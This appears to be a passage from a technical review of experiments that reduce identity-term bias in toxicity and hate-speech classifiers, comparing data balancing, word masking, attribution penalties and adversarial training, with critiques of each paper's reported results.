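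The likely cause is the share of toxic comments in the new training set, which rose from about 8% to 50% while the threshold stayed at 0.5. Reichert and colleagues cut the number of harmless identity comments from 192,401 in the labelled data to 50,000 and added toxic ones, whereas Dixon and colleagues had added harmless ones. However, the retrained model missed less abuse, and the reported false negative rate on identity comments fell from 8% to 5%. Both figures are too low to fit the model's AUC of 0.76 and are probably shares of all comments instead of toxic ones.

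A second test seems more favourable. The researchers collected 1,984 tweets in which members of the US House of Representatives mention an identity, and assumed that none was toxic. Their model flagged 6.9% and Perspective flagged 10.3%, but the two products are unrelated, so comparing them cannot show what the balancing did. The tweets that the retrained model wrongly flagged included one wishing Muslims a happy Ramadan and another marking Transgender Day of Visibility. The researchers attributed these errors to a lack of training examples about religion and sexuality, and to templates with few positive contexts.

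### Training without identity comments

If comments about identity groups teach a classifier the wrong association, a developer might leave them out of the training data. Bikkanur and Zorian (2019) tried this in *Debiasing Personal Identities in Toxicity Classification* with BERT, a language model that Google had already trained on a large amount of general text. They fine-tuned two copies of BERT, which means they trained them further on labelled examples. They used 360,975 Civil Comments with little or no labelled identity content for one copy and an ordinary sample of the same size for the other, then tested both on real comments.

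Overall AUC was nearly the same, at 0.973 without identity comments and 0.970 with them. The results for individual groups differed more. In each cell below, the first figure is for the ordinary sample and the second for the filtered one.

| Group mentioned | Subgroup AUC | BPSN AUC | BNSP AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gay or lesbian people | 0.861 → 0.817 | 0.87 → 0.944 | 0.973 → 0.927 |
| Black people | 0.866 → 0.837 | 0.85 → 0.913 | 0.977 → 0.955 |
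| Muslims | 0.870 → 0.870 | 0.88 → 0.953 | 0.975 → 0.938 |
| Women | 0.937 → 0.927 | 0.955 → 0.954 | 0.959 → 0.960 |

For the first three groups, BPSN AUC rose, which points to fewer false alarms, while BNSP AUC fell, which points to more missed abuse. This pattern is expected if a classifier gives lower scores to everything about a group, including abuse. Bikkanur and Zorian suggest that the model tends to classify this material as harmless because its training data contained so little of it. The lower subgroup AUCs support this explanation. For gay and black people, the model trained without identity comments was worse at distinguishing abuse of the group from harmless mentions of it, a skill that context-sensitive training is meant to teach.

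The removal was probably incomplete. The published counts for the filtered data add up to about 1.29 million comments, but raters had checked fewer than half a million of the Civil Comments for mentions of identity, so many of the filtered comments must have gone unchecked.

### Hiding identity terms

A milder option is to keep the comments but remove the identity terms from them. Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, removed mentions of 50 identity terms from the Wikipedia training data and fine-tuned RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT. Each term's false positive rate correlated at 0.93 with its rate when the same model was trained on the original data, so the terms with the most false positives before the removal still tended to have the most after it. The fine-tuned model labelled the one-word text "gay" as toxic.

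Removal did work on a network with no earlier training on general text. The correlation fell to 0.09, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, but only when the researchers removed every mention. Leaving even a few mentions of a term such as "gay" brought the old pattern back. Such a network is a poor substitute for the ordinary RoBERTa, however, because its accuracy without any removal was 67.4% in the same experiments, compared with RoBERTa's 94.3%.

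Steed and colleagues suspected that RoBERTa had learned from its earlier training how people use these words. Some of the same researchers then tested a related idea, that other words in a comment can stand in for a hidden identity term. Panda, Kobren and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Just Clean It, Proxy Clean It*, fine-tuned BERT on the Wikipedia comments after replacing selected words with a blank. Their method, D-BIAS, blanks out the identity terms and any word that often appears alongside one. It measures the association between a word w and a term a with pointwise mutual information:

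PMI(w, a) = log [ P(w and a together) ÷ (P(w) × P(a)) ]

The value is zero if the two words occur together as often as chance would predict, and higher if they do so more often. The researchers rescaled the value to run from −1 to 1 and blanked out every word whose score with any identity term passed a threshold. They compared D-BIAS with untreated BERT, with blanking out only the identity terms, and with blanking out 30% of all words at random. Each figure is an average over identity terms and five runs.

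| Words blanked out in training | False positive rate, templates | False positive rate, real comments | Accuracy, real comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.31% | 3.55% | 90.68% |
| Identity terms only | 7.69% | 3.44% | 90.66% |
| 30% of words at random | 7.72% | 4.87% | 90.81% |
| Identity terms and associated words (D-BIAS) | 1.81% | 1.69% | 89.77% |

Hiding only the identity terms made almost no difference, which agrees with Steed and colleagues. Random blanking did not help either, so the benefit of D-BIAS came from the particular words it removed, not from training on damaged text in general. The improvement from D-BIAS is stronger evidence than success on sentences similar to the training data would be, because the untreated model is the right comparison and the blanked-out comments look nothing like the templates.

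The averages hide large differences between terms. Untreated BERT flagged almost every harmless template sentence containing "gay" or "homosexual". With D-BIAS, the rate for "homosexual" fell to about 30%. For "gay", Panda and colleagues give 38% in the text and 18% in a figure caption. They also report that accuracy on the "gay" templates rose from about 50% to 83%. If half of those sentences are harmless, as in the original template set, only the 18% rate is consistent with that accuracy. The retrained model would then have missed about 16% of the toxic sentences containing "gay", while the untreated model missed almost none.

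The results on real comments were similar. False alarms halved, but accuracy on comments mentioning identity terms fell by almost a point, so the model probably missed more abuse in these comments too. This may be because the list of words associated with "gay" includes not only "homophobia", "lesbian" and "sexuality" but also "sucks", "die" and several slurs, which a toxicity classifier needs to learn from.

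The original bias also appeared much milder on real comments. Untreated BERT flagged 8.2% of harmless real comments containing "homosexual", compared with nearly all of the harmless templates. D-BIAS reduced the 8.2% to 3.5%. Template tests can therefore greatly exaggerate both the bias and the benefit of reducing it.

### Longer lists of identity terms

Most of these methods depend on someone listing the right words. In *TIDE*, Klu and Sethi (2023) compiled a vocabulary of 15,123 identity terms, including plurals, misspellings and combinations such as "trans folks". Race, nationality or ethnicity accounts for 13,762 of the terms, and religion for only 355. They also built a tool that uses the vocabulary to find mentions of identity. It can take grammar into account, since "black" may describe a car rather than a person.

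They then repeated the balancing experiment of Dixon and colleagues on Civil Comments. One version chose harmless Wikipedia text using the original short list of terms, and another used the new tool's longer vocabulary. The longer vocabulary made toxicity rates in the training data more even across groups. The classifier's AUCs on template sentences were also more even but lower overall, so part of the gain in equality came with a loss of accuracy. A third version, which added copies of existing comments with the identity terms swapped, had the highest and most even AUCs.

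Klu and Sethi present these results only as a chart, and AUCs for whole groups do not show how many harmless sentences a site would flag. They mainly compare ways of balancing, with the short list as the baseline. The test is no more like the Wikipedia additions than it was in the original experiment, but it suits the third version better, because filling a template is similar to swapping a term in a comment.

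### Disguised copies of false alarms

Shrestha and Srinivasan (2025), in *Debiasing by obfuscating with 007-classifiers promotes fairness in multi-community settings*, changed the training data without using a list of identity terms. They ran a trained toxicity classifier on labelled tweets outside its training data and collected every non-toxic tweet it flagged as toxic. In each of these tweets, they found the word whose removal most changed a second classifier's confidence and replaced it with a random word, repeating this until the second classifier's prediction changed. They then added the altered tweets to the training data as non-toxic examples and retrained the original classifier.

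The altered tweets often make no sense, but they are only used for training. They are meant to stay close to texts that the classifier gets wrong while pushing it towards the correct answer. Because the method treats all false alarms alike, developers don't have to decide in advance which groups to protect.

The researchers tested it on three sets of tweets, including the Founta tweets, and compared each retrained classifier with its original on real tweets held back from training. They defined bias as the difference in false positive rates between groups of tweeters, whose ethnicity they inferred from dialect. The results are therefore about dialect bias and provide no direct evidence about words such as "gay" or "Muslim".

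The difference between groups shrank by 6% to 14% for a simple neural network, averaged over ten runs, depending on the data set and the helper. In one typical case, the false positive rate fell from 20.7% to 18.5% for the groups with more false positives and from 9.5% to 8.6% for white-aligned English. The gap narrowed from 11.2 percentage points to 9.9, leaving nearly nine tenths of it.

Some older methods narrowed the gap much further, but with serious drawbacks. On the same tweets, one that deletes and duplicates training examples cut the gap by 60%, but did so by raising the false positive rate from 9.5% to about 31% for white-aligned English and from 20.7% to about 35% for the other groups. Shrestha and Srinivasan therefore counted a method as successful only if it shrank the gap by at least 4%, raised no false positive rate, and lowered F1 by no more than 5%. Their method met all three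 conditions in 48 of 60 combinations of classifier, data set and helper. It succeeded least often on the largest classifier, a version of BERT with 340 million parameters, where it met them in about 60% of the combinations.

The experiment does not show whether the disguise is necessary. The researchers tried adding the unaltered false alarms with the label "toxic", which predictably made the results worse, but they did not report adding them unaltered with the correct label. Some or all of the benefit could therefore come just from training the classifier on more harmless tweets of the kind it gets wrong.

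## Experiments that change the training objective

Instead of changing the training data, researchers can change the training objective, or loss. The usual loss for one comment is cross-entropy:

Cross-entropy = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

Here y is 1 for a toxic comment and 0 for a harmless one, and p is the classifier's score. A harmless comment adds 0.11 to the loss if it scores 0.1, and 2.30 if it scores 0.9. The loss depends only on y and p, so relying on the word "gay" increases it only when that produces a wrong score.

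### Predicting identities as a second task

Vaidya, Mai and Ning (2019), in *Empirical Analysis of Multi-Task Learning for Reducing Identity Bias*, trained a neural network to give each comment ten scores, one for toxicity and nine for the identities it might mention. They expected that a model with a separate output for "mentions gay people" would be less likely to confuse a mention with abuse. Detoxify's "unbiased" model uses a similar second task. The loss for each comment is

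Loss = β × [α × toxicity loss + (1 − α) × sum of the nine identity losses]

Each part of the loss is a cross-entropy. The researchers set α to 0.6 after trying several values. They set β to 3 for harmless comments that mention an identity and to 1 for all others, so a false alarm on a comment that mentions an identity is weighted three times as heavily as any other mistake.

The researchers used the 1.8 million comments in Civil Comments. Raters had labelled identities in only 405,130 of them, so a first network predicted the labels for the rest. The fairest baseline is a network of similar design trained only to predict toxicity. Compared with it, the two-task network raised precision (the share of flagged comments that are toxic) from 0.84 to 0.88 and recall (the share of toxic comments it flags) from 0.55 to 0.59. The researchers report BPSN AUCs about 5–7% higher than those of the ordinary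 networks, with clear gains for comments mentioning gay, black, Muslim and Jewish people.

Vaidya and colleagues report that subgroup AUC rose by about 3% on average. This doesn't quite fit with their power mean of the nine subgroup AUCs, which rose by less than 1%, from 0.932 to 0.941. On a small template test, the network gave every harmless sentence a score of 0.40 or less and every toxic one at least 0.80, but Perspective also classified all of these sentences correctly at a threshold of 0.5.

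It is also unclear which change helped. Another network learned to predict five kinds of toxicity instead of identities and did no better than the ordinary ones, so the benefit did not come simply from having more tasks. But the researchers did not report a network with the triple weight and no identity task, and the weight alone should reduce false alarms.

Schäfer, Heid and Klinger (2024), in *Hierarchical Adversarial Correction to Mitigate Identity Term Bias in Toxicity Detection*, tested a second task without the triple weight. They fine-tuned BERT on 100,000 Civil Comments to predict both toxicity and whether a comment mentions any identity. F1 for detecting mentions rose from 0.59 to 0.93, but F1 for toxicity did not improve, going from 0.64 to 0.63. F1 over all comments can stay the same while false alarms about one group fall, so this result is consistent with the gains in BPSN AUC.

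### Penalising the importance of identity terms

A more direct approach is to measure how much an identity term contributes to a score and add that contribution to the loss. Liu and Avci (2019), in *Incorporating Priors with Feature Attribution on Text Classification*, used a measure called integrated gradients. It starts from an uninformative input, changes it gradually into the real comment, and records how strongly the score responds to each word along the way:

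Importance of word i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + t(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dt

Here x is the comment as a list of numbers, x′ is the uninformative input, and f is the classifier. The importances of all the words add up to the difference between the two scores. The new loss is

Loss = cross-entropy + λ × sum of (importance of each identity term)²

Liu and Avci set λ to one million, which heavily penalizes almost any reliance on a listed term. They trained a small neural network on 95,692 Wikipedia Talk comments and compared it with three others of the same design: one with ordinary training, one that gave comments with identity terms ten times the usual weight, and one that replaced every identity term with the same placeholder. In the table, false alarms and missed abuse are shares of all real comments containing identity terms, and each figure is an average of five runs.

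| Training | Importance of "gay" | False alarms | Missed abuse | AUC, real identity comments | AUC, templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.272 | 1.1% | 5.7% | 0.910 | 0.885 |
| Identity comments weighted | 0.353 | 1.2% | 5.5% | 0.945 | 0.850 |
| Placeholder | −0.006 | 0.8% | 8.1% | 0.882 | 0.930 |
| Importance penalty | 0.000 | 0.8% | 5.8% | 0.949 | 0.952 |

The penalty reduced false alarms on real comments by about a quarter and left missed abuse almost unchanged. On templates, the false positive equality difference fell from 2.77 to 0.01, so the improvement again looked much larger on templates than on real comments. The score for "I am gay" fell from 0.915 to 0.141, while the score for "I am straight" rose from 0.085 to 0.144.

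### Sampling and occlusion

Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, applied a similar penalty to BERT. They wanted to penalise what a word contributes on its own while still letting the model learn from its combinations with other words. Their measure, sampling and occlusion, works in four steps:

1. Find an identity term in a comment.
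2. Use a language model to replace the words around it with other plausible words, several times over.
3. For each version, compare the classifier's output with the term present and with the term masked.
4. Average the differences.

If s is the model's raw output for "hate" minus its raw output for "not hate", then

φ(w) = average of [s(text) − s(text with w masked)]

Loss = classification loss + α × sum of φ(w)² over the identity terms in the text

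If "Muslim" raises s by an average of 2 regardless of the surrounding words, the penalty is 0.4 when α is 0.1. If the word raises s only alongside particular words, most sampled versions show no effect, so the penalty is small. The researchers also tried a simpler penalty that masks the term in the original sentence without sampling.

They fine-tuned BERT on 24,353 posts from Gab, a social network popular with the far right, and separately on 7,896 sentences from the white supremacist forum Stormfront. The list for Gab had 25 terms, taken from the words that a simpler classifier weighted most heavily. To measure false alarms, they collected 12,500 New York Times articles containing these terms and assumed that none was hate speech. The results below are for models trained on Gab, averaged over ten runs.

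| Training | False positive rate, news articles | Hate speech found on Gab | F1 on Gab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 22.2% | 66.8% | 67.9 |
| Identity terms removed | 10.2% | 60.1% | 63.4 |
| Masking penalty without sampling | 10.6% | 69.7% | 64.1 |
| Sampling and occlusion, α = 0.1 | 16.8% | 69.0% | 69.5 |
| Sampling and occlusion, α = 1.0 | 9.9% | 69.4% | 66.7 |

The stronger penalty more than halved the false positive rate with little loss of F1. Deleting the terms reduced false positives about as much, but that model found less hate speech than the penalized model. This difference is the best evidence that the penalty did more than make BERT ignore the listed words. The Stormfront results are less clear. The false positive rate fell from 7.7% to 4.6% with the stronger penalty and barely changed with deletion, but the deletion model found slightly more of the hate speech than the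 penalized model (57.0% against 54.4%).

Purohit, Iqbal and Mullick (2021), in *Reproducibility Report*, reran the experiments with the original code and got less favourable results. On Gab, with α at 0.1, the false positive rate on news articles fell from 29.5% to 25.4%, while deleting the identity terms reduced it to 15.7%. On Stormfront, with α at 1.0, the rate rose from 8.1% to 9.1%, a difference smaller than the usual variation between runs. They report no results for the stronger penalty on Gab, where the original gain was largest, so the replication weakens the Stormfront result more than the main one.

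### Using subjectivity when an identity term is present

Zhao, Zhang and Hopfgartner (2021), in *SS-BERT*, argued that identity terms can be useful evidence, so a model should not simply give them less attention. They noticed that among comments with identity terms, BERT's false positives tended to be factual in tone, such as "men and women are segregated in mosques", while the toxic comments it correctly flagged usually expressed more opinion. Comments without identity terms showed no consistent pattern of this kind.

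SS-BERT uses a free tool called TextBlob to score each comment from 0 (factual) to 1 (opinionated). The researchers add an artificial word to the end of the comment and set all 768 numbers that represent it to this score. If the comment contains one of 25 listed identity terms, BERT can use the artificial word. If not, a mask hides it. The method therefore changes the model's input and leaves the form of the loss alone:

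Loss = (weight for the comment's label) × cross-entropy

The weight compensates for the shortage of toxic comments, and the original BERT uses it too. The researchers compared the two models on four data sets, averaging ten runs.

| Data | Comments with a listed term | False positives, BERT → SS-BERT | False negatives, BERT → SS-BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stormfront | 21.2% | 34 → 34 | 57 → 55 |
| Tweets labelled for racism and sexism | 19.9% | 149 → 146 | 117 → 117 |
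| Founta tweets | 4.2% | 227 → 214 | 78 → 81 |
| Wikipedia Talk | 6.0% | 750 → 738 | 168 → 170 |

The reductions are small, at most 6%. The false-positive counts cover every test comment, including the large majority without a listed term, and Zhao and colleagues do not report false positives separately for comments that mention an identity. F1 improved on all four sets, but by no more than 0.014, which is within the variation between runs. A version that used the subjectivity score for every comment improved F1 only on Stormfront, which gives some support to using the score only when an identity term is present.

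Subjectivity is also an unreliable sign of toxicity, because praise and sympathy can be as opinionated as abuse. SS-BERT wrongly flagged a comment whose writer hoped that an event would not cause hatred of Muslims. TextBlob had given that comment a subjectivity score of 0.9. Some of the abusive comments that SS-BERT missed had a factual tone and scored close to 0.

### Training an encoder against identity labels

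Schäfer and colleagues also tried to stop BERT from representing particular groups. Their model has a shared encoder, which turns a comment into numbers, and four small classifiers that take those numbers as input. One predicts toxicity. The other three predict whether the comment mentions any identity, which of five classes that identity belongs to (such as religion), and which of 24 specific identities it is (such as Muslim).

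In adversarial correction, each small classifier learns to do its own task as well as possible, while the encoder learns to make the chosen identity tasks harder. At each training step the encoder's weights θ change as follows:

θ ← θ − η × (∂J_tox/∂θ − λ₁ ∂J_any/∂θ − λ₂ ∂J_class/∂θ − λ₃ ∂J_identity/∂θ)

Each J is the loss of one small classifier, and η sets the size of the step. Ordinary training subtracts the gradient of a loss to reduce it. A positive λ reverses the sign for that task, so training changes the encoder to make the identity harder to predict. A negative λ trains the encoder to help with the task, and a λ of zero leaves the task out.

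The researchers trained their models on 100,000 comments from the Civil Comments dataset and tested them on 42,870. In a second experiment, they removed every comment about religion from the training data, then tested the models on comments about religion and on the rest.

| Model | F1, toxicity | F1, naming the identity | F1 on other comments, trained without religion | F1 on religion, trained without religion |
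|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original BERT | 0.64 | 0.07 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| Corrected for any mention | 0.63 | not given | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Corrected for the specific identity | 0.63 | 0.05 | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Corrected for the identity, helped with mention and class | 0.63 | 0.24 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Corrected for identity and class, helped with mention | 0.64 | 0.08 | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Associated words masked | 0.55 | 0.03 | 0.57 | 0.53 |

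Correcting for specific identities did not harm toxicity detection on ordinary test comments, but masking 751 words associated with identities did. Schäfer and colleagues conclude that the correction also improves generalisation, because F1 on the unfamiliar subject of religion rose by 0.01 to 0.02. But they ran each model only once, and a difference that small could easily be chance. All the corrected models also did slightly worse than the original on comments that were not about religion.

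The identity-prediction results make it doubtful that the gain came from removing identity information. The original encoder already gave little information about specific identities, so there was little to remove. The identity was much easier to predict from one corrected model than from the original (F1 of 0.24 against 0.07), yet that model gained as much on religion as another with an F1 of 0.08. Also, one small classifier's failure to predict the identity does not prove that the encoder has lost the information.

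The corrected models showed no general advantage in other tests. On nine outside data sets, average F1 was 0.61 for the original model and 0.60 or 0.61 for the three models corrected for specific identities. On HateCheck, one of the nine, F1 stayed at 0.75 to 0.76. On Civil Comments about gay or lesbian people, the corrected models had an F1 of 0.59 to 0.61, compared with 0.62 for the original. On comments about black people, they scored 0.66 to 0.67, compared with 0.65. On comments about atheists, of which there were only 280, they scored 0.48 to 0.62, compared with 0.52.

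The most encouraging evidence comes from individual comments. The original classifier flagged a harmless remark that every Texan and Republican should be blessed with a gay or transgender child, and a corrected model did not. But the researchers picked such examples to illustrate corrected errors. They give no false positive rates for comments that mention identities, so the experiment cannot show whether these errors became less common.

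### Explanations as a test and as a training signal

Input-based explanations measure how much each word contributes to a prediction. In *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) compared 16 variants of them on hate speech detection. They used BERT, the similar RoBERTa, and three language models with three to eight billion parameters. The comments came from Civil Comments and a related Jigsaw dataset, and mentioned groups defined by race, gender or religion.

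The first analysis tested whether explanations can reveal biased predictions. For each comment, it compared the importance of the identity term with the change in score under a swap test. On comments about race, the correlation for BERT ranged from 0.06 with the worst explanation method to 0.66 with the best. For the language model Qwen3-4B, the highest correlation was 0.32. The best method for BERT measures how much the score changes when the identity term is masked, so some correlation with a swap test is expected.

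Asking a language model directly whether its predictions were biased worked less well. Qwen3-4B labeled only 86 of its 4,000 predictions as biased, and the scores for those 86 changed less after an identity-term swap than the scores for the rest.

Explanations were a poor guide to choosing between models. The researchers ranked seven versions of each BERT-type model, and four ways of prompting each language model, by how much importance the explanations gave identity terms on a validation set. They checked this ranking against swap tests on new comments. No explanation method predicted the results as well as running the swap test on the validation set, which is simpler and often takes less computation. A lower average importance for "black" or "Muslim" is therefore not a good reason to choose one classifier over another. Neither explanations nor validation results predicted better than chance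 how the models would rank on differences between groups in false positive or false negative rates.

Explanations were more useful in training. The researchers added a penalty to the loss:

Loss = task loss + α × average importance of the identity terms

They chose α using both accuracy and fairness on the validation set, and averaged the results of three runs. The penalty substantially reduced the differences between groups in missed abuse for race, gender and religion, usually with little loss of accuracy. For religion, differences in false alarms also shrank. But the results for race with integrated gradients, the measure that Liu and Avci used, show that one kind of error can become more even across groups while the other becomes less even. In the table, each gap is the difference between comments about black people and those about white people, in percentage points. L1 and L2 are two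 ways of combining the numbers that represent a word.

| BERT model | Gap in false positive rate | Gap in false negative rate | Average score change after a swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.0 | 8.9 | 3.6 |
| Integrated gradients penalty, L1 | 3.3 | 2.1 | 3.0 |
| Integrated gradients penalty, L2 | 3.7 | 3.4 | 2.9 |

The gap in false alarms more than tripled, even though the researchers had chosen these models for a small gap on the validation set. The original gap was small, so the increase may matter less than the large improvement in missed abuse. But this evidence gives no reason to prefer the retrained models if the goal is fewer false alarms about one group.

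Combining a penalty with balanced training data further reduced the effect of swapping identity terms, in one case from 4.5 points to almost zero. This result has the same weakness as Garg and colleagues' placeholder, because a model that ignores identity terms also passes a swap test perfectly.

### Does lower importance mean more use of context?

These penalties are based on the assumption that a model which relies less on an identity term will rely more on the words around it. It could instead ignore the term or use other words as substitutes for it.

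Comparing a penalised model with one whose input has a placeholder in place of each identity term tests whether the penalised model simply ignores those terms. In Liu and Avci's experiment, both models raised equally few false alarms, but the placeholder model missed 8.1% of comments and the penalised model missed 5.8%. The Gab results are similar. The penalised models therefore kept some useful information about identity terms, although the Stormfront results do not show the same advantage.

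However, a classifier can improve without giving identity terms less importance. When Liu and Avci gave comments with identity terms more weight, the importance of "gay" rose from 0.272 to 0.353 and that of "homosexual" from 0.085 to 0.388. The AUC on real comments with identity terms also rose, to 0.945, almost as high as with the penalty. The penalized model still did better on templates and had slightly fewer false alarms. But a word's importance does not by itself show how well a model distinguishes abuse of a group from harmless mentions.

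Substitution is harder to rule out. In Panda and colleagues' experiment, false alarms fell sharply only when the researchers hid associated words as well as identity terms. Kennedy and colleagues list the words that mattered most to their model after they applied their penalty. "Poisoned" and "blamed" had moved up the ranking, which fits a model that has learned more about hateful language. But "alive" had risen 1,013 places and "stayed" 5,606, and neither word is hateful, so some of the context the model used may have been a new set of accidental associations.

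A single importance score also mixes two kinds of reliance on a term, which *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers* (2022) separates. A term is necessary if changing it would change the prediction, and sufficient if it produces the same prediction whatever the other words are. In "I hate Muslims", "Muslims" should be necessary for a hate speech label, because hate speech needs a protected target, but not sufficient. A penalty on overall importance can reduce both kinds of reliance. A penalty on importance averaged over different neighbouring words, as in sampling and occlusion, comes closer to penalising sufficiency alone.

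The false pattern can also be a combination of concepts. *Concept-Based Explanations to Test for False Causal Relationships* (2023) examines whether classifiers label a comment toxic whenever it describes a protected group in negative emotional language. For example, the harmless comment "Muslims are being attacked daily" in Civil Comments mentions both a group and violence. A model could flag that combination even if the word "Muslims" had no effect on its own.

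A more basic objection is that importance scores may not reflect what a model uses. The usual check is to mask the words that an explanation ranks highest and see how much the prediction changes. Wang and colleagues found that explanations that did well on this check were not consistently better at finding biased predictions. For BERT, the explanation that did best on the check correlated at only 0.40 with the swap test, while the one that correlated best, at 0.66, was among the worst on the check.

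Training on a score can also make that score less informative. After Wang and colleagues penalised the attention that BERT gave to identity terms, attention became a much worse guide to which predictions would change when those terms were swapped. Measures based on masking a word still worked, and so did most measures based on gradient size. This partly answers the objection, because other measures can still detect bias after one has been penalised, but a developer who trains on one measure has to check the result with another.

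## Experiments in which debiased models did no better than the original

Several methods that have reduced bias in other language tasks have not done so in toxicity classifiers. Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, tried some of them on a version of the Founta dataset with 32,000 toxic and 54,000 non-toxic tweets. Their original model was RoBERTa-large with ordinary fine-tuning. They compiled three word lists: identity terms such as "gay", slurs for minority groups, and swear words that name no group. For each list, they measured the false positive rate on the test tweets containing its words.

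### Training alongside a bias-only model

One method trains two models together. The main model reads the whole tweet, while a bias-only model sees just the listed words in it. Training combines their predictions:

Combined probability of a label ∝ p × bᵍ

Here p is the main model's probability for the label and b is the bias-only model's. The exponent g, which training adjusts for each tweet, sets how much the bias-only model counts.

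Suppose a tweet contains a swear word. The bias-only model gives "toxic" a probability of 0.95, the main model gives it 0.5, and g is 1. The combined probability is 0.95. If the tweet is toxic, the loss is only 0.05, compared with 0.69 for the main model alone, so this tweet barely changes the main model. If the tweet is harmless, the loss is 3.00, which trains the main model to use the rest of the tweet to recognize that it is harmless. After training, the researchers use only the main model.

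Zhou and colleagues built one bias-only model from the swear words and another from all three lists. They did not use one built from identity terms alone because its predictions were too inaccurate to help. Identity terms appear in only 602 of the 12,893 test tweets, so a model given only those terms has no information about most tweets.

The table gives results for these two models and for the filtering methods described below. Each figure is an average of three runs, and the number after ± is the standard deviation.

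| Training | False positive rate, identity terms | F1, identity terms | False positive rate, swear words | F1, all tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10.2% ± 1.3 | 89.8 | 64.7% | 92.3 |
| Bias-only model, swear words | 14.0% ± 1.5 | 87.0 | 43.7% | 85.6 |
| Bias-only model, all three lists | 11.2% ± 1.7 | 85.5 | 44.5% | 86.9 |
| Random third of the data | 9.3% ± 0.7 | 89.5 | 67.2% | 92.2 |
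| Third chosen by AFLite | 11.3% ± 1.1 | 90.2 | 68.0% | 91.9 |
| Most ambiguous third | 7.4% ± 1.0 | 89.2 | 64.4% | 92.5 |
| Hardest third | 6.3% ± 0.9 | 89.5 | 62.0% | 92.6 |
| Easiest third | 5.9% ± 0.7 | 86.8 | 60.3% | 91.9 |

Both bias-only methods reduced false positives on swear words by about a third, but neither reduced them on identity terms, where the original model's rate was 10.2%. Overall accuracy fell from 94% to about 90%. The model with a 14.0% false positive rate on identity terms is a weak test of the method, because the bias-only model paired with it was not given identity terms. The model trained against all three lists is the fairer test, and its rate of 11.2% is within the original's normal variation.

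The test is also small. The published rates imply that only about 290 of the 602 tweets were harmless. If so, the original model flagged about 30 of them, the model trained against all three lists flagged 33, and the model trained against swear words flagged 41. In the test for slurs, the false positive rates are close to multiples of one fourteenth, which suggests that only 14 of the 553 tweets were harmless. On a second data set, debiasing raised the false positive rate on identity terms from 25.0% to 28.6%.

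### Training on a third of the data

Zhou and colleagues also tried discarding two thirds of the training tweets, hoping to remove those that lead a classifier to rely on single words. They used two methods, AFLite and DataMaps, to choose which tweets to keep. AFLite repeatedly trains simple classifiers on random parts of the data and removes the tweets that they easily classify correctly. DataMaps trains the full model once and records the probability the model gives each tweet's correct label during training. Tweets are easy if this probability is high on average, hard if it is low on average, and ambiguous if it varies most.

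AFLite did not help, but training on the hardest third of the data lowered the false positive rate on identity terms to 6.3%. A random third gave 9.3%, so the smaller training set does not explain the improvement. Training on the hardest third also reduced false positives on tweets in African American English from 16.8% to 13.7%, with no loss of overall F1. These results are an exception to the negative findings, although the improvement on identity terms amounts to only about 11 fewer false positives than the original model in a test of about 290 harmless tweets.

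Training on the easiest third gave an even lower false positive rate, 5.9%, but F1 on tweets with identity terms fell by three points. Since false positives had become rarer, the model must have missed more abuse. Its false positive rate on African American English also rose, to 19.5%.

### Later results on the same tweets

*Take its Essence, Discard its Dross!* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) repeated the bias-only method using all three lists. With RoBERTa-large, the false positive rate on identity terms was 6.9%, well below the 11.2% that Zhou and colleagues had found. The rate fell from 8.4% without treatment to 6.4% with the smaller RoBERTa-base, but rose from 9.2% to 10.2% with BERT. For RoBERTa-large, Lu and colleagues took the untreated figure from the earlier study instead of training their own untreated model, so part of that difference may come from the training setup. The method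 can therefore work, despite its failure in 2021, but its benefit is unreliable.

Deleting the listed words had a worse result. Chuang, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating Biases in Toxic Language Detection through Invariant Rationalization*, removed every word on the three lists from both the training and the test tweets. The false positive rate on tweets that had contained identity terms rose from 8.4% to 18.3%, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points over three runs. Overall F1 fell by less than one point, so a developer who checked only overall performance would have missed the increase. Lu and colleagues instead masked the words during training and left them in the test tweets. With RoBERTa-large, this lowered the rate modestly, from 10.2% to 8.2%.

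Two more elaborate methods did much better on false alarms. Chuang and colleagues trained three networks together. A generator selects some of the words in a tweet, and two predictors judge toxicity from the selected words. One predictor also receives the tweet's category, which is the word list it matches, if any. The generator's loss is

Loss = L₁ + selection penalty + λ × max(0, L₁ − L₂)

L₁ is the loss of the predictor without the category, and L₂ is the loss of the predictor with it. The selection penalty keeps the selected words few and close together. If knowing the category improves predictions, then the same selected words mean different things in different categories, and the last term trains the generator to select words with a more stable meaning. The classifier used after training, which consists of the generator and the predictor without the category, had a false positive rate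 of 3.4% on identity terms, compared with 8.4% for the original, while overall F1 fell only from 91.7 to 91.0.

Lu and colleagues trained a classifier with three branches. One reads the whole tweet, another reads only the listed words, and the third combines the two. At test time they subtract the part of the prediction that comes from the listed words alone:

Debiased prediction = prediction from all three branches − prediction from the listed words alone

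This method keeps the effect an identity term has in combination with its context. With RoBERTa-large, the false positive rate on identity terms was 3.75%, and F1 over all tweets was almost unchanged at 92.1.

In both experiments, however, the retrained classifiers probably missed more abuse. F1 on the 602 tweets with identity terms fell from 90.1 to 85.5 for Chuang and colleagues, and from 89.8 to 86.7 for Lu and colleagues. If about 290 of these tweets were harmless, the scores imply that the share of toxic tweets missed roughly doubled in both experiments, from about 11% to more than 20%. The drop barely affects overall F1 because so few tweets in the test set contain identity terms.

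There is another reason to doubt that the generator and predictors learned to use context. Chuang and colleagues also trained a version whose categories were dialects instead of word lists. It received no information about identity terms, yet its false positive rate on them was also 3.4%. For each version, the researchers chose the saved copy with the fewest false positives among those with an acceptable F1 on validation data. That rule favours a model that flags less of everything, and the paper describes using it only for the debiased models.

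### Relabelling tweets in African American English

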